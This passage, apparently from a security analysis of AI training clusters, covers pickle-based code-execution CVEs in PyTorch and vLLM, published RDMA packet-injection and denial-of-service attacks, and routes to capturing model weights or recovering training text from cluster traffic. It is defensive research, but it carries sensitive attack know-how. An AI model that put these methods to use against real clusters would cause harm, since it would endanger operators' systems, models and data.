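| CVE-2024-48063 | PyTorch RemoteModule | Unpickles it | 9.8 | Disputed |
| CVE-2025-47277 | vLLM PyNcclPipe | Unpickles it | 9.8 | Accepted, fixed in 0.8.5 |
| CVE-2024-10190 | Horovod elastic mode | Unpickles it | 9.8 | Standing, no fix listed |

Treating Horovod separately could be justified because its rendezvous server is meant to store values and runs code only as a side effect of the format, whereas RPC is meant to run code. The reason may simply be that PyTorch has active developers with a written policy who objected, and nobody objected on Horovod's behalf. Horovod's entry has no note of a dispute.

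Either way, the outcomes do not show how dangerous each case is. In all five, an attacker who can get a message to the receiver can run code on it. A rejected entry means that the software violated no guarantee, not that it is safe. The operator still has to keep strangers away from the port, so premise 1 has to hold for any job that uses these features.

### What scanners do with a rejected entry

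Many organisations learn about flaws from scanners, programs that compare installed software with databases such as the CVE list. NIST keeps rejected entries in its own database but hides them from ordinary searches. Snyk, which makes a scanner, revoked its advisory, commenting that the issue "was deemed not a vulnerability".

Other companies acted later or not at all. A user who worked with pre-trained models described, in a PyTorch developer forum thread titled *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, upgrading PyTorch from 2.2.2 to 2.4.1 because the Black Duck scanner had flagged the RPC problem. The upgrade made no difference because there was no fix to install. PyTorch's developers replied that the entry had been rejected and that the software was fine in a trusted environment. The user passed this on to the Black Duck team, who removed the flag.

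Checkmarx's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command ('Command Injection')* lists the rejected flaw with a score of 10 out of 10. Red Hat's general entry was still open in late 2025 and still listed version 2.2.2 as the fix. Fedora, a Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors, had a separate entry. Its maintainer closed that entry because the Fedora package did not include PyTorch's distributed features, according to *CVE-2024-5480 python-torch* (Benatto, 2024).

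The rejection spared people who never use those features an irrelevant warning, but scanners may no longer warn people who run RPC across several machines about a port that runs strangers' code. A wrong version number can also suppress a warning. A scanner that relies on OSV's entry for CVE-2024-48063 would stop reporting it once the user installed 2.5.0, even though RemoteModule still worked the same way.

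Users may not know which of these groups they belong to. vLLM uses PyTorch's distributed features even on a single machine, so a person who only wants to run a model may have a TCPStore open without asking for one. A scanner that checks version numbers can't detect this, so finding it requires checking which ports are open and who can reach them.

### How much training uses RPC

Large training jobs in 2026 probably make little use of RPC. There seems to be no public count, but the documentation, updated in May 2026, describes the framework as "in maintenance mode", which means its developers are keeping it working rather than extending it. GPU support is still in beta, and the documentation discourages using that support with several features that training would need, including the one that computes gradients across machines. RemoteModule, the subject of CVE-2024-48063, does not support data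 in GPU memory.

This makes RPC a poor fit for exchanging gradients, which are computed on GPUs and have to move between them as fast as possible. The documentation suggests other uses, such as a *parameter server*, a central process that stores weights and sends them to workers. Parameter servers were common before all-reduce largely replaced them, and some older or smaller systems may still use them.

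Development has concentrated on collective operations. PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* (2017), whose current version dates from April 2026, lists four built-in systems for running them, including NCCL. In version 2.14, PyTorch's developers made it the default to run collective operations while other calculations run, as an optimisation. Meta's work on clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, described in the first section, is also about collective operations.

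PyTorch also accepts RPC calls only after a script starts the RPC framework. A job that uses only all-reduce and all-gather never starts it, so CVE-2024-5480 does not apply to that job, even though the vulnerable code is installed on every machine.

Such a job can still use pickle. PyTorch has versions of some collective operations that use it to exchange Python objects instead of arrays of numbers, which is convenient for sending settings or file names. A stranger would have to join the group or alter its traffic to exploit this, but an intruder who controls one rank could send the others a malicious object and run code on them. This is an inference from how pickle works, and none of the five reports tested it.

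## How RDMA decides whether to accept a packet

Over RDMA, whether a forged gradient gets into a training job depends on a few comparisons that the receiving network card makes in hardware.

Those comparisons catch damaged packets, lost packets and programs that write to the wrong place, but they do not establish who sent a packet. ReDMArk (Rothenberger et al.) and NeVerMore (Taranov et al.), two studies at ETH Zurich, showed that an attacker could supply the values that real cards check. Both studies used storage and benchmark traffic rather than a training job.

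### The checks in order

An RDMA packet starts with a routing header, which holds the addresses of the sending and receiving ports. A transport header follows, with the numbers that identify the connection, and then come the data and two checksums. One-sided reads and writes have an extra header with a memory address, a length and a memory key. The receiving card handles such a packet in five steps:

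1. It recomputes the checksums and discards the packet if they don't match.
2. It looks in its table of open connections for the sender's address together with the *queue pair number*, a 24-bit value that identifies the connection on the receiving machine.
3. It compares the *packet sequence number*, also 24 bits long, with the number it expects next on that connection.
4. It checks that the connection may use the memory region that belongs to the 32-bit memory key, that the requested addresses lie inside that region, and that the region permits the operation (some regions allow reading but not writing).
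5. It reads or writes the memory.

For a two-sided message, the card skips step 4 and puts the data in a buffer that the receiving program has prepared. On InfiniBand, the card also checks the packet's partition key, which identifies a group of machines that may communicate with each other.

Suppose that, in the earlier ring example, rank 1 sends its partial sum, 5, to rank 2 as a one-sided write to queue pair 300 with sequence number 7,001. Rank 2's card finds an open connection from rank 1's address to queue pair 300. The sequence number is the next one due, and the memory key permits writing at the requested address, so the card writes the 5. If a packet from someone else arrived first with the same header values but a 50 in place of the 5, the card would write the 50.

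| What the card checks | What the check is for | How an attacker might pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums | Detecting damage | Compute them by the public method |
| Sender's address | Finding the connection | Share the sender's card, or take over its address |
| Queue pair number | Finding the connection | Predict it, because cards assign numbers in order |
| Packet sequence number | Keeping packets in order | Try every value |
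| Memory key | Selecting a memory region | Predict it, on some cards |
| Address range | Keeping access inside the region | Predict where the region lies |
| Permission | Limiting what a connection may do | Request an operation that the region allows |

### Tokens in clear text

*Bedrock*, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, points out that the headers and data cross the network unencrypted. An in-path attacker who sees one packet therefore learns the addresses, the queue pair number and the memory key, and can get the next sequence number by adding one to the packet's own.

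An RDMA memory key is a token that the sender includes in the packet. In the TLS handshake that NCCL can use for its TCP connections, by contrast, each side proves that it knows a cryptographic key without sending it. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand: Security Overview and Guidelines* (2025) describes InfiniBand's keys as "access tokens" that play no part in cryptographic operations.

The checksums involve no secret. If a checksum were just the last digit of the sum of the numbers in a packet, a packet with 3, 4 and 5 would have the checksum 2. Someone who changed the 5 to 50 could add the numbers again, get 57, and write 7 as the new checksum. The real method is more complicated but also public, so a correct checksum shows only that the packet has not changed since someone computed it. A *message authentication code* is a similar short value that only someone with a secret key can compute. Researchers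 proposed replacing InfiniBand's checksum with one as early as 2005, according to *sRDMA*, a talk on encrypted RDMA (Taranov, 2021).

Sequence numbers do not stop an attacker from resending an old packet, because they repeat quickly. Taranov gives the top speed of a ConnectX-5, a card from Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA), as 200 million packets a second. At that speed, the card uses all the 24-bit numbers in 84 milliseconds and starts over, so a recorded packet's number soon becomes valid again.

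NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* makes a stronger case for the keys. It says the hardware enforces them, so "even root access on a compromised server can't override them", and a card discards any request with the wrong memory key "even in the face of an active attack". Both claims can be true without solving the problem. An intruder with full control of one machine cannot turn off the key check on another machine's card, but can pass it by presenting the right key.

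### The ten weaknesses in ReDMArk

An attacker who can't see the traffic has to guess the values, so Rothenberger and colleagues studied how cards from Mellanox and Broadcom choose them and how programs use them. They found ten weaknesses, which Taranov and Rothenberger list with the source code of the tests.

Six of the ten weaknesses make a value easier to guess. The cards generated memory keys with too little randomness, started the generator from a fixed state, and used the same generator for every program. On Broadcom cards, each key was exactly 256 higher than the last, so anyone who received one key could work out the keys before and after it. Memory regions lay one after another. Queue pair numbers went up by one with each connection, and many open-source programs started every connection at the same sequence number.

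Two weaknesses make a correctly guessed memory key more useful to an attacker. The first is that a card ties a key to a *protection domain*, which is a set of queue pairs and memory regions that belong together, rather than to a single connection. Many of the open-source projects that Rothenberger and colleagues examined put all their connections in one domain, so a key meant for one client also worked for the others. Memory windows, a feature of the cards, can restrict a key to one queue pair, but none of the 13 RDMA systems that Xing and colleagues examined used them. The second weakness is implicit on-demand paging, which lets a program open its whole address space under one key.

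The remaining two weaknesses are the lack of encryption and authentication in the protocol and the lack of ways to detect an attack.

Rothenberger and colleagues considered four kinds of attacker: an ordinary user on another machine who can open RDMA connections to the victim, a remote administrator, an in-path attacker, and malware on a machine that uses RDMA. The study implemented six attacks:

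| Attack | How it works |
|---|---|
| Packet injection | An administrator of another machine forges packets that appear to come from the victim's partner |
| Forced errors | The forged packets are malformed, and the card shuts the connection down |
| Unauthorized memory access | A client guesses another client's memory key and uses it |
| Queue pair exhaustion | A client opens connections until the card has none left |
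| Slowdown | One or two machines flood a card with requests |
| Hidden data transfer | Malware uses RDMA to send data out without the processor's involvement |

The exhaustion attack works because a card supports far fewer connections than 24-bit numbers allow. The limit was 32,707 on the Broadcom cards and 261,359 on the Mellanox cards. The slowdown attack cut other clients' read speed to between a tenth and an eighth of normal.

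To inject a packet, the attacker still had to find the right sequence number. According to Xing and colleagues, ReDMArk's tool could try every value in 10 seconds on Mellanox cards and 23 seconds on Broadcom cards. But the tool worked only on RoCE, and it built packets through raw network sockets, which operating systems reserve for administrators.

### Injection by an ordinary user

RDMA cards offer no raw access to InfiniBand, so forging native InfiniBand packets had seemed impossible. Taranov and colleagues found a way to have the card itself build the forged packets. Their method also works on RoCE and does not require administrator rights.

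The method combines two properties of RDMA that each look harmless alone. First, a packet contains the queue pair number of its destination but not of its source. The designers left out the source number because a connection has only two ends, and the receiving card stores the sender's number when the connection opens. Second, the cards let any user create a queue pair that points to any destination, even if another queue pair on the same machine already uses that destination.

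*Exploiting RDMA Mistakes in NVMe-oF Storage Applications* (Taranov, 2022) gives an example of how these work together. The victim's program uses queue pair 256 to communicate with queue pair 171 on a second machine (numbers are in decimal). An attacker with an ordinary account on the victim's machine creates queue pair 291 and connects it to 171 as well. Packets from 256 and 291 leave through the same network card with the same sender's address and the same destination number, so the second machine cannot tell them apart and treats both as the victim's.

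Creating the extra queue pair sends nothing over the network, so the impersonation is hard to notice. The attack also worked on connections belonging to the operating system's kernel, which ordinary users should not be able to access.

The attacker needs the destination's address, its queue pair number and the current sequence number. The address is public. Taranov and colleagues tested how predictable queue pair numbers were on 31 cards of five models: the ConnectX-3, ConnectX-5 and ConnectX-6 Dx from Mellanox, and two from Broadcom. Every card assigned the numbers in order and, after a restart, started from a fixed value between 16 and 1,536. An attacker who can open a connection can infer from its number that lower numbers belong to earlier connections. Otherwise, they can wait for a scheduled restart and try the first numbers after the starting value.

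The study's main target was NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that lets one machine use the disks in another. Taranov and colleagues turned four attacks on RDMA into seven attacks on this protocol, and tested them on its two most popular implementations. An ordinary user could read and alter data on a remote disk, bypassing the file system's access controls. A training cluster that keeps its data or saved models on such disks may be more directly exposed through its storage than through NCCL, because researchers have carried out the attack on storage but not one on NCCL.

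### Why 24 bits are too few

The sequence number is the only value in this attack that the attacker has to find by trial and error. It has 2^24 (16,777,216) possible values. On a 25 Gb/s ConnectX-6 Dx, NeVerMore's tool tried all of them in 1.6 seconds, sending about 10.5 million packets a second. If the victim's connection is idle, the attacker finds the right number after 0.8 seconds on average.

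A simpler version of the tool took 124 seconds. A forged connection stops after 128 packets because it never receives acknowledgements, and opening a new one is slow. Taranov and colleagues avoided this delay by spreading the packets over many queue pairs. An attacker can keep guessing because wrong guesses do not affect the victim's connection and the card does not lock anyone out for making them.

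The time grows quickly with the number of unpredictable bits:

| What the attacker has to guess | Bits | Time to try everything at 10.5 million packets a second |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 24 | 1.6 seconds |
| A sequence number as long as TCP's | 32 | 7 minutes |
| Sequence number and a random queue pair number | 48 | 311 days |
| Both of these and a random memory key | 80 | 3.7 billion years |

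The packet format could therefore give a good deal of protection against an attacker who can't see the traffic, but the tested cards lost most of it by assigning numbers in a predictable order. Even random numbers would protect less than the table suggests. Two machines may have many connections open between them, and an attacker needs to match only one. Faster cards also shorten the search. At 200 million packets a second, trying every 48-bit value would take only 16 days.

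### IPsec and two users of one card

Some cards can apply IPsec, the obvious remedy, to RoCE themselves. Taranov and colleagues set up an IPsec channel between two ConnectX-6 Dx cards and tried ReDMArk's and NeVerMore's tools on it. NeVerMore's tool succeeded, but ReDMArk's failed because IPsec can detect and drop packets sent through raw sockets.

An IPsec rule applies to a pair of IP addresses, and two users who share a card also share its address. The attacker's card therefore encrypted and authenticated the forged packets with the same key as the victim's packets. IPsec can sometimes separate programs by port number, but all RoCE traffic has the same destination port, and the source port is arbitrary. Only the queue pair number distinguishes the connections, and IPsec does not interpret it.

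IPsec thus authenticated the machine, not the user. In a training cluster, it should keep out a remote administrator without the keys, but it would not separate two jobs that share a network card. It also works only with RoCE, since native InfiniBand packets are not IP packets.

### Congestion notices and disconnect requests

Some RDMA messages are easier to forge than data packets because the card makes fewer checks on them. When a switch is overloaded, it marks the packets passing through it. The receiving card responds to a marked packet by sending the source a congestion notice, and the source slows that connection down. The notice must contain the right queue pair number, but its sequence number is always zero, so an attacker doesn't have to guess the sequence number.

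Taranov and colleagues forged these notices on a RoCE network while a benchmark program was writing data from one machine to another. They sent 10 million notices over 20 seconds, and the connection's speed fell from 2,713 megabytes per second to 0.04. At that speed, the 448 megabytes that each GPU sends in the first section's example would take about three hours instead of a sixth of a second. When they aimed the notices at a different connection on the same card, the benchmark did not slow down, so the forged notices caused the slowdown, not the extra traffic.

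The attacker needed administrator rights, because ordinary RDMA software cannot send congestion notices. IPsec would have blocked these notices. *LoRDMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later described another denial-of-service attack on the traffic control of RDMA networks that needs only a low rate of traffic.

Disconnect requests are even less well protected. Many programs open and close RDMA connections through a part of the operating system called the connection manager, which gives each connection a secret 32-bit key. A disconnect request must contain both sides' keys, but the manager accepts it from any sender. Taranov and colleagues showed that an ordinary user on any machine in the network could disconnect two other machines, even with IPsec turned on. They had read the keys from the network, where the manager sends them in clear text.

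They also found a way to guess the keys for connections on a machine where the attacker has an account. The manager picks one random number when it starts and combines it with a counter, so the keys of two consecutive connections usually differ in a single bit. An attacker who opens two connections has to guess 32 bits for one key and 3 for the position of the differing bit. Trying all 2^35 (about 34 billion) combinations takes a little under an hour at 10 million a second.

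This attack probably does not work on NCCL, which exchanges connection details over its own TCP connections. It also relies on how programs respond. On the tested cards, a forged request only produced a notification, and the programs then closed the connection themselves.

The last attack in NeVerMore uses up a machine's RDMA connections and needs no forged messages. Linux lets administrators limit how many TCP connections each user opens, but by default all users share one limit for RDMA connections. If a local user uses up the shared limit, no other program on the machine can open a new RDMA connection. This could stop a training job from starting on a shared machine. Linux's RDMA controllers can set limits per user, but Taranov and colleagues found that few administrators knew about them.

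### Who assigns the addresses

A local user's packets leave through the victim's own network card, so they already have the right sender address. A remote administrator has to take over that address first, and how hard that is depends on the type of network.

On RoCE, the address is an ordinary IP address, and an administrator can set their machine's IP address to any value. The network may still deliver replies to the address's real owner, but the administrator doesn't need them. The network can impose its own limits. *Securing OCI InfiniBand SuperClusters* explains that machines in Oracle's RoCE clusters have no access to the training fabric until they authenticate to the switch, which then restricts them to their own cluster. This should keep an administrator away from other customers' machines, but it does not by itself stop them from using another machine's address inside their own cluster.

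On InfiniBand, a central program called the *subnet manager* assigns each port a local identifier, or LID, and machines are not supposed to choose their own. According to NVIDIA's guide, the hardware blocks any attempt by an application to change its address. But Taranov and colleagues found that an administrator could change a port's LID with a standard diagnostic tool, and on their cluster this worked every time. The subnet manager restored the correct LID, but that could take several seconds, and trying all the sequence numbers took only 1.6 seconds.

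The two accounts are compatible if the protection depends on the operator's configuration. InfiniBand has a *management key*, which a port can require before it accepts any change to its settings. According to NVIDIA's user manual for its fabric management software, the key defaults to 0 and the protection level defaults to the weakest. The operator has to set a random key to turn the check on. NVIDIA also has a firewall in the card's firmware that stops a machine from sending subnet management messages. Either measure would probably block the change of LID, which requires such a message.

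The sources also disagree about whether another identifier, the GUID, can be faked. Each card permanently stores this 64-bit number, which the subnet manager uses to recognise a machine and decide which group it belongs to. NVIDIA's article on multilayered security describes the GUID as hard-coded, "making spoofing nearly impossible". But Oracle's engineers found that customers who rent whole machines from the company, with full administrator rights, could change the GUID. NVIDIA's own guide also warns operators not to trust the GUID that an untrusted card reports.

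If two cards report the same GUID, the subnet manager may shut out both, so an attacker could disconnect a machine by copying its GUID. Oracle prevents this by recording every card's GUID at the factory and giving the subnet manager a complete map of which card belongs at which port. The manager then disables only the port where the wrong GUID appears. Oracle also gives every device its own management key and changes the keys daily. Its engineers say most InfiniBand operators use one key for the whole network.

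These measures make it harder for an administrator to take over another machine's address. They have no effect on a local user, whose packets come from the right port with the right LID and GUID. Oracle's *InfiniBand Security* therefore advises operators to secure the machines themselves, because a fabric "is only as secure as its least secure InfiniBand host".

### What carries over to a training job

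A card makes the same checks on gradients as on storage requests, so some form of injection is plausible, but the conditions are different.

The local-user attack works only if the attacker and the victim share a network card without virtualization. Virtualization makes one card look like several, each with its own address, so the attacker would not share the victim's address. The attack matters most where several small jobs share a machine. A large job that has its machines to itself is exposed only if an intruder has an account on one of them.

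The remote attack requires a link without IPsec and, on InfiniBand, management settings that let the attacker change an address. These conditions may well hold for an intruder with administrator rights on one machine in a job. The intruder could then send data into a connection between two other machines, which counts against premise 2, that such an intruder gains little more from the network. ReDMArk demonstrated the attack on RoCE, and NeVerMore demonstrated it on both RoCE and InfiniBand, but that it would work in a training cluster remains an inference.

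A storage connection may be idle for long periods, and its sequence number then stays the same while an attacker searches for it. During a training all-reduce, the number changes millions of times a second. A random guess still has one chance in 16.8 million of matching, however the number changes, so at NeVerMore's speed an attacker would guess correctly about once every 1.6 seconds.

The effect of a hit is less clear. NCCL moves gradients in large writes that the card splits into many packets, and a forged packet in the middle of a write might not fit the sequence. The card could then treat it as an error and close the connection, which would stop the job without corrupting any data. To change a gradient, the attacker would also need the right memory key and address. NCCL's receiving rank sends these to its partner over the training fabric. An in-path attacker can read them there, but a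 remote administrator has to predict them.

### Newer cards and vendor fixes

The newest card in either study's published results is the ConnectX-6 Dx, and NeVerMore's fastest test ran at 25 gigabits per second. Training fabrics in 2026 use newer cards that run at hundreds of gigabits per second. No one seems to have published an injection test on these cards, so it is unknown whether they still assign queue pair numbers in order.

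*Noisy Neighbor* (2025) tested newer hardware for a different weakness. It studied how NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a card with its own programmable processors, behaves when several customers' programs share one machine. One customer could overload the card's internal caches and processing units, cutting another's bandwidth by up to 93.9% and increasing delays by a factor of up to 1,117. The attack targets availability, uses only legitimate requests, and does not involve guessing any of the values in a packet.

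*MTRDMA* (November 2026) defends against this kind of overload by limiting how many queue pairs and memory regions each customer can create. It requires no change to the card, the operating system or the applications. In its tests, the limits reduced the victim's performance loss from 94.5% to 0.08%. They would also stop one user from taking all of a machine's RDMA connections, as in NeVerMore's exhaustion attack, but they don't protect against forged packets.

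Taranov and colleagues proposed several fixes for injection. A firmware update could forbid two queue pairs on one machine from having the same destination. The card would then have to search its existing connections each time it opened a new one, and an attacker could learn which destinations were in use from the requests the card refused. A better solution is to add four bytes to each packet for the source's queue pair number. This would stop a local user but not a remote administrator on RoCE, who can write any number into a forged packet, and it would require a change to the InfiniBand standard. Bedrock uses programmable switches to check whether a packet came from where its sender's address belongs, which requires no change to the cards.

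There is little sign that the basic checks have changed. NVIDIA's 2025 guide still lists them as addresses, a sequence number, two checksums and the memory key. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which presents an RDMA design for programmable network cards, still cites the earlier attacks as evidence that memory keys and sequence numbers are insufficient. NVIDIA now offers operators the Secured Bare Metal Cloud profile, which turns on random management keys and a list of permitted GUIDs. These settings protect the subnet manager and address assignment, so they mainly help against a remote administrator.

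The packet format has no field for the source number, so newer cards that follow the same standard almost certainly have the same gap. But whether queue pair numbers and memory keys are predictable depends on how each vendor's cards assign them. A vendor could make both random in a firmware update without affecting compatibility. Operators can check their own cards by opening a few connections in a row and comparing the numbers.

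## What an attacker on the training network could read

An in-path attacker can read the unencrypted traffic without the guesswork needed to forge an RDMA packet. What the attacker learns depends on how engineers have split the model. Some arrangements send every weight across the training network in each step, while others rarely send weights.

### What the ranks exchange

The table follows the traffic analysis by Avesani and colleagues, except that they do not discuss sharding within one machine.

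| How the job is split | What the ranks exchange | How often | Usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients | Once per weight update | Training fabric |
| Fully sharded training | Weights and gradients | Weights twice per step, gradients once | Training fabric, or NVLink if the sharding stays within a machine or rack |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations and their gradients | Once in each direction per batch | Training fabric |
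| Tensor parallelism | Activations and their gradients | Four times per layer | NVLink |
| Mixture of experts | Activations of single tokens | Four times per expert layer | Depends on where the experts are |

In *fully sharded* training, described in the first section, each rank stores only a piece of the weights. The ranks gather every layer's weights twice per step, first in the forward pass, which computes the model's output, and again in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. They then add up the gradients, and each rank keeps the part for its own piece. Avesani and colleagues put the total traffic at about 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism. Two of the three exchanges carry weights, so weights make up about two thirds of the traffic.

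A milder version keeps a full copy of the weights on every rank and splits only the work of updating them. Each rank updates its own portion, and an all-gather then distributes the new values, so the whole model still crosses the network once per update.

*Pipeline parallelism* gives each GPU consecutive layers of the model. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so eight GPUs could take 12 each. Each GPU sends its *activations*, the intermediate results for every token, to the next GPU, which sends back the gradients of those activations. The weights stay on their own GPUs. In the small example model from the first section, about 50 megabytes cross each boundary between GPUs in each direction for every batch of 32 texts.

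*Tensor parallelism* splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so the GPUs must combine their results often. In the same example, they need an all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. Engineers therefore usually keep these GPUs in one machine, where an attacker on the fabric cannot see the traffic.

A *mixture-of-experts* model has several alternative blocks, called experts, in some of its layers and sends each token to only one or a few of them. If the chosen expert is on another GPU, the token's activations travel there and back. With eight GPUs and one expert per token, each GPU in the example would send 175 megabytes per expert layer in every pass forward and back.

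Large jobs combine several of these methods, typically with tensor parallelism inside machines and the others between them.

Recommendation systems often work differently. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui et al., 2026) describes how ByteDance, which runs TikTok, trains its recommendation models with parameter servers. Each server stores part of the model, and throughout training, workers fetch weights over an RDMA network (RoCE) and push updates back. The production training system measured in the paper had 124 servers and 346 workers.

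### A model with 70 billion weights

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each, or 140 gigabytes in total, and fully sharded training spreads them evenly over 64 machines. Each machine stores about 2.2 gigabytes of weights and has to receive the other 138 gigabytes during one forward pass. If each machine has eight network cards running at 400 gigabits per second, it can receive 400 gigabytes per second, so the transfer takes at least a third of a second. It receives the same weights again for the backward pass.

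This calculation assumes that each weight enters the machine once and reaches its eight GPUs over NVLink. Anyone who recorded all the traffic to and from one machine during a single forward pass would have the complete model, because the machine also sends its own 2.2 gigabytes of weights over the same cables.

The engineers could instead shard the weights only within each machine. Each machine would hold all 140 gigabytes, with 17.5 gigabytes on each of its eight GPUs, and would gather the layers over NVLink. The machines would exchange only gradients, not weights, over the fabric during a step.

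The drawback is memory. Avesani and colleagues estimate that training often needs 4 to 10 times as much memory as the weights alone. For this model, that would be 560 to 1,400 gigabytes per machine, or 70 to 175 gigabytes per GPU, which is more than many GPUs have. Spread across a rack of 72 GPUs connected by NVLink, the same total would be only 8 to 19 gigabytes per GPU. Newer racks may therefore keep weights from crossing the fabric, even if nobody planned it as a security measure.

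The weights still leave the machines when the job saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model. The checkpoint travels over the host network or a separate storage network, where an attacker might intercept it more easily.

### Who can see the traffic

A switched network delivers each packet only to its destination, so most attackers cannot see other machines' traffic by default. A remote administrator whose machine is outside the job receives none of the job's data unless they make a training machine send it to them, for example by presenting a guessed memory key. A local user shares the network card with the job, but the card writes incoming data directly into the job's memory, which that user cannot read.

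A host-network attacker cannot see the fabric either, but the weak checks during bootstrap might let them join the job. If the attacker took rank 3's place, the other ranks would send them everything meant for rank 3. In the fully sharded example, that would be almost the whole model within one forward pass. The attacker could not supply rank 3's own weights, so the training would go wrong, but probably only after the other weights had arrived. The attacker would also need a connection to the training fabric, unless the job sent its data over TCP. No one seems to have tested this on a training cluster.

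The in-path attacker is in the best position, but may need access to more than one cable. If the eight cards in the example share the load equally, each cable carries only about 17 gigabytes per forward pass. Many clusters also connect each of a machine's cards to a different switch, so an attacker who controlled one switch might get only an eighth of every layer, which isn't enough for a working model.

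Recording is difficult too. The complete model would fit on an ordinary disk, but the attacker would have to capture 400 gigabytes per second for a third of a second. But a slower recorder could capture different layers at different training steps. The weights change only slightly from one step to the next, so the combined copy would probably still work.

### Premise 2 and secrecy

Premise 2, that an attacker who already controls a trusted machine gains little more from the network, is mostly true if the attacker wants to steal the weights. It is clearly true in a simple data-parallel job, where every machine has the whole model. In a fully sharded job, every layer passes through each machine's GPU memory in each step, and anyone with administrator access to the machine can copy it from there.

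When pipeline parallelism splits a model into eight stages, an intruder on one stage has only an eighth of the layers. Listening to the network would not usually reveal the other layers, because the stages exchange activations, not weights. The intruder would be more likely to get the full set of weights from a checkpoint, which a training machine can often read from shared storage.

ByteDance's system is an exception because it splits the model across 124 parameter servers. If the servers hold equal shares, an intruder on one of them would have less than 1% of the model. The intruder could get much more from the weights that the other servers send to workers.

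The premise does not cover an attacker who controls a switch or a cable but no training machine. This attacker starts with none of the weights and could get all of them from the network. The argument has to rely on premise 1 to rule that out, so premise 1 has to cover switches, cables and the people who manage them, as well as the machines.

Weights keep changing during training, but this offers little protection, because each forward pass uses a complete set of weights and a copy from the last days of training would be almost as good as the finished model. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) argues that weights are more exposed once a finished model is serving users, partly because they then stay unchanged for long periods. It also argues that a model in service runs on rented hardware in many places, while training stays on a few closely managed clusters, which is a reasonable ground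 for worrying less about training.

### Has anyone captured weights this way?

No published work appears to demonstrate capturing weights from a live training network. The closest result is *Hermes Attack* (2020), which reconstructed complete neural networks by recording traffic on PCIe, the connection between a computer's processor and its GPU. The attack worked on three GPU platforms, but it targeted trained models in use and required physical access to the inside of the machine.

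It does show that an attacker can rebuild a model from raw traffic without help from the software that sent it. Jain and colleagues explain that this is possible because machine learning software stores weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order. The order and size of the transfers therefore reveal where each layer begins and what shape it has. The same reasoning probably applies to fully sharded training, which also gathers its layers in a regular order.

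### Recovering text from gradients

An attacker may be able to learn something about the training data even when a job exchanges only gradients. A GPU computes its gradients from the text it has just processed, and *gradient inversion* is the attempt to reconstruct that text from the gradients. Most research on it concerns federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model by sending a central server their gradients but not their records.

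Early attacks started with random input, computed its gradients and adjusted the input until those gradients matched the ones the attacker had read. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), this method came from work on images, and for text it depends heavily on the starting input.

Newer attacks use geometry to narrow down which tokens were in a batch. A language model represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the hidden dimension. For some of the model's weights, the gradient is a mixture of the lists for all the tokens in the batch. Suppose d is 3 and the batch has two tokens. Their lists are two arrows in three-dimensional space, and an attacker can use the gradient to find the plane that contains both. The attacker can then discard every token in the vocabulary whose arrow points out of that plane. If the batch has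 a third token whose arrow points out of the plane, the three arrows span the whole space and the test excludes nothing. The method therefore works only if the batch has fewer than d tokens.

Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, made this approach less sensitive to small errors. Their attack gradually adjusts the numbers until they fit the geometry of 15 layers at once, rather than accepting or rejecting whole tokens. They tested it on the 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, using passages from Wikipedia. Given the combined gradients of eight 16-token passages, it recovered text that scored 92 out of 100 for overlap with the original. With four passages, storing the gradients at 16-bit precision, which is common in training, lowered the score only from 99 to 94.5, while the score for an earlier attack, DAGER, dropped to zero.

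These batches are tiny by the standards of a training cluster. Eight passages of 16 tokens make 128 tokens, whereas each GPU in the example by Avesani and colleagues processes 65,536 per update. That is about 85 times the example's hidden dimension of 768, which is too many tokens for the geometric test. Kalikman and colleagues acknowledge that the signal weakens or disappears as the number of tokens approaches the hidden dimension.

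That limit may not apply to every attack. The attack in *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) first collects likely tokens, then builds candidate sentences with the language model's help, and finally chooses the set whose gradients best add up to the observed total. Li and Li tested it on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using film reviews cut off at 512 tokens. For a batch of 16 reviews, it scored 76 out of 100, while DAGER scored 32. They also report recovering meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews, which could contain up to 65,536 tokens, as many as one GPU processes in the example.

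This is the best evidence that large batches do not guarantee privacy, but film reviews are a narrow kind of text and easier to guess than the mixture of text in a large training run. The exact scores may also be unreliable, because the paper labels several identical figures as two different overlap measures.

### What changes on a training cluster

Neither study captured its gradients from a network. In federated learning, the server receives each participant's gradients separately, whereas the ranks in a ring pass on partial sums. An in-path attacker who sees what a rank receives and what it sends could subtract one from the other to recover that rank's own gradient. In the first section's ring, rank 1 receives 1 and sends 5, so its own gradient is 4.

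On a real cluster, the ring usually passes through all the GPUs in a machine before it leaves. Subtraction would then give the total for the machine, not for one GPU. With eight GPUs each processing 65,536 tokens, this total would cover 524,288 tokens, far more than in either experiment. Rounding would add errors to the result.

The attacker also needs the current weights. According to *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026), these attacks assume full knowledge of the model's structure and parameters. That assumption is realistic in federated learning, where the server has the model. On a training cluster, an in-path attacker could read the weights from the same cables as the gradients if the job is fully sharded. In an ordinary data-parallel job that trains a new model, the attacker would usually have only the gradients.

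Jobs that fine-tune a public model on private text are probably the most exposed. Anyone can download the starting weights, the batches may be small, and the text is more likely to be sensitive than pages collected from the web.

Activations may be more revealing than gradients. In pipeline parallelism and mixture-of-experts models, the ranks send separate activations for each token rather than a sum over the batch. In a GPT-style model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker who knew the earlier layers could try every token in the vocabulary in the first position, find the one that produces the observed activations, and then repeat this for the second position. A large batch would not prevent this. This is an inference from how the models work, and none of these studies tested it on pipeline traffic.

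An intruder who already controls a machine in the job usually gains little from reading network traffic, because that machine can often read the training data directly from shared storage.

### What sizes and timing reveal

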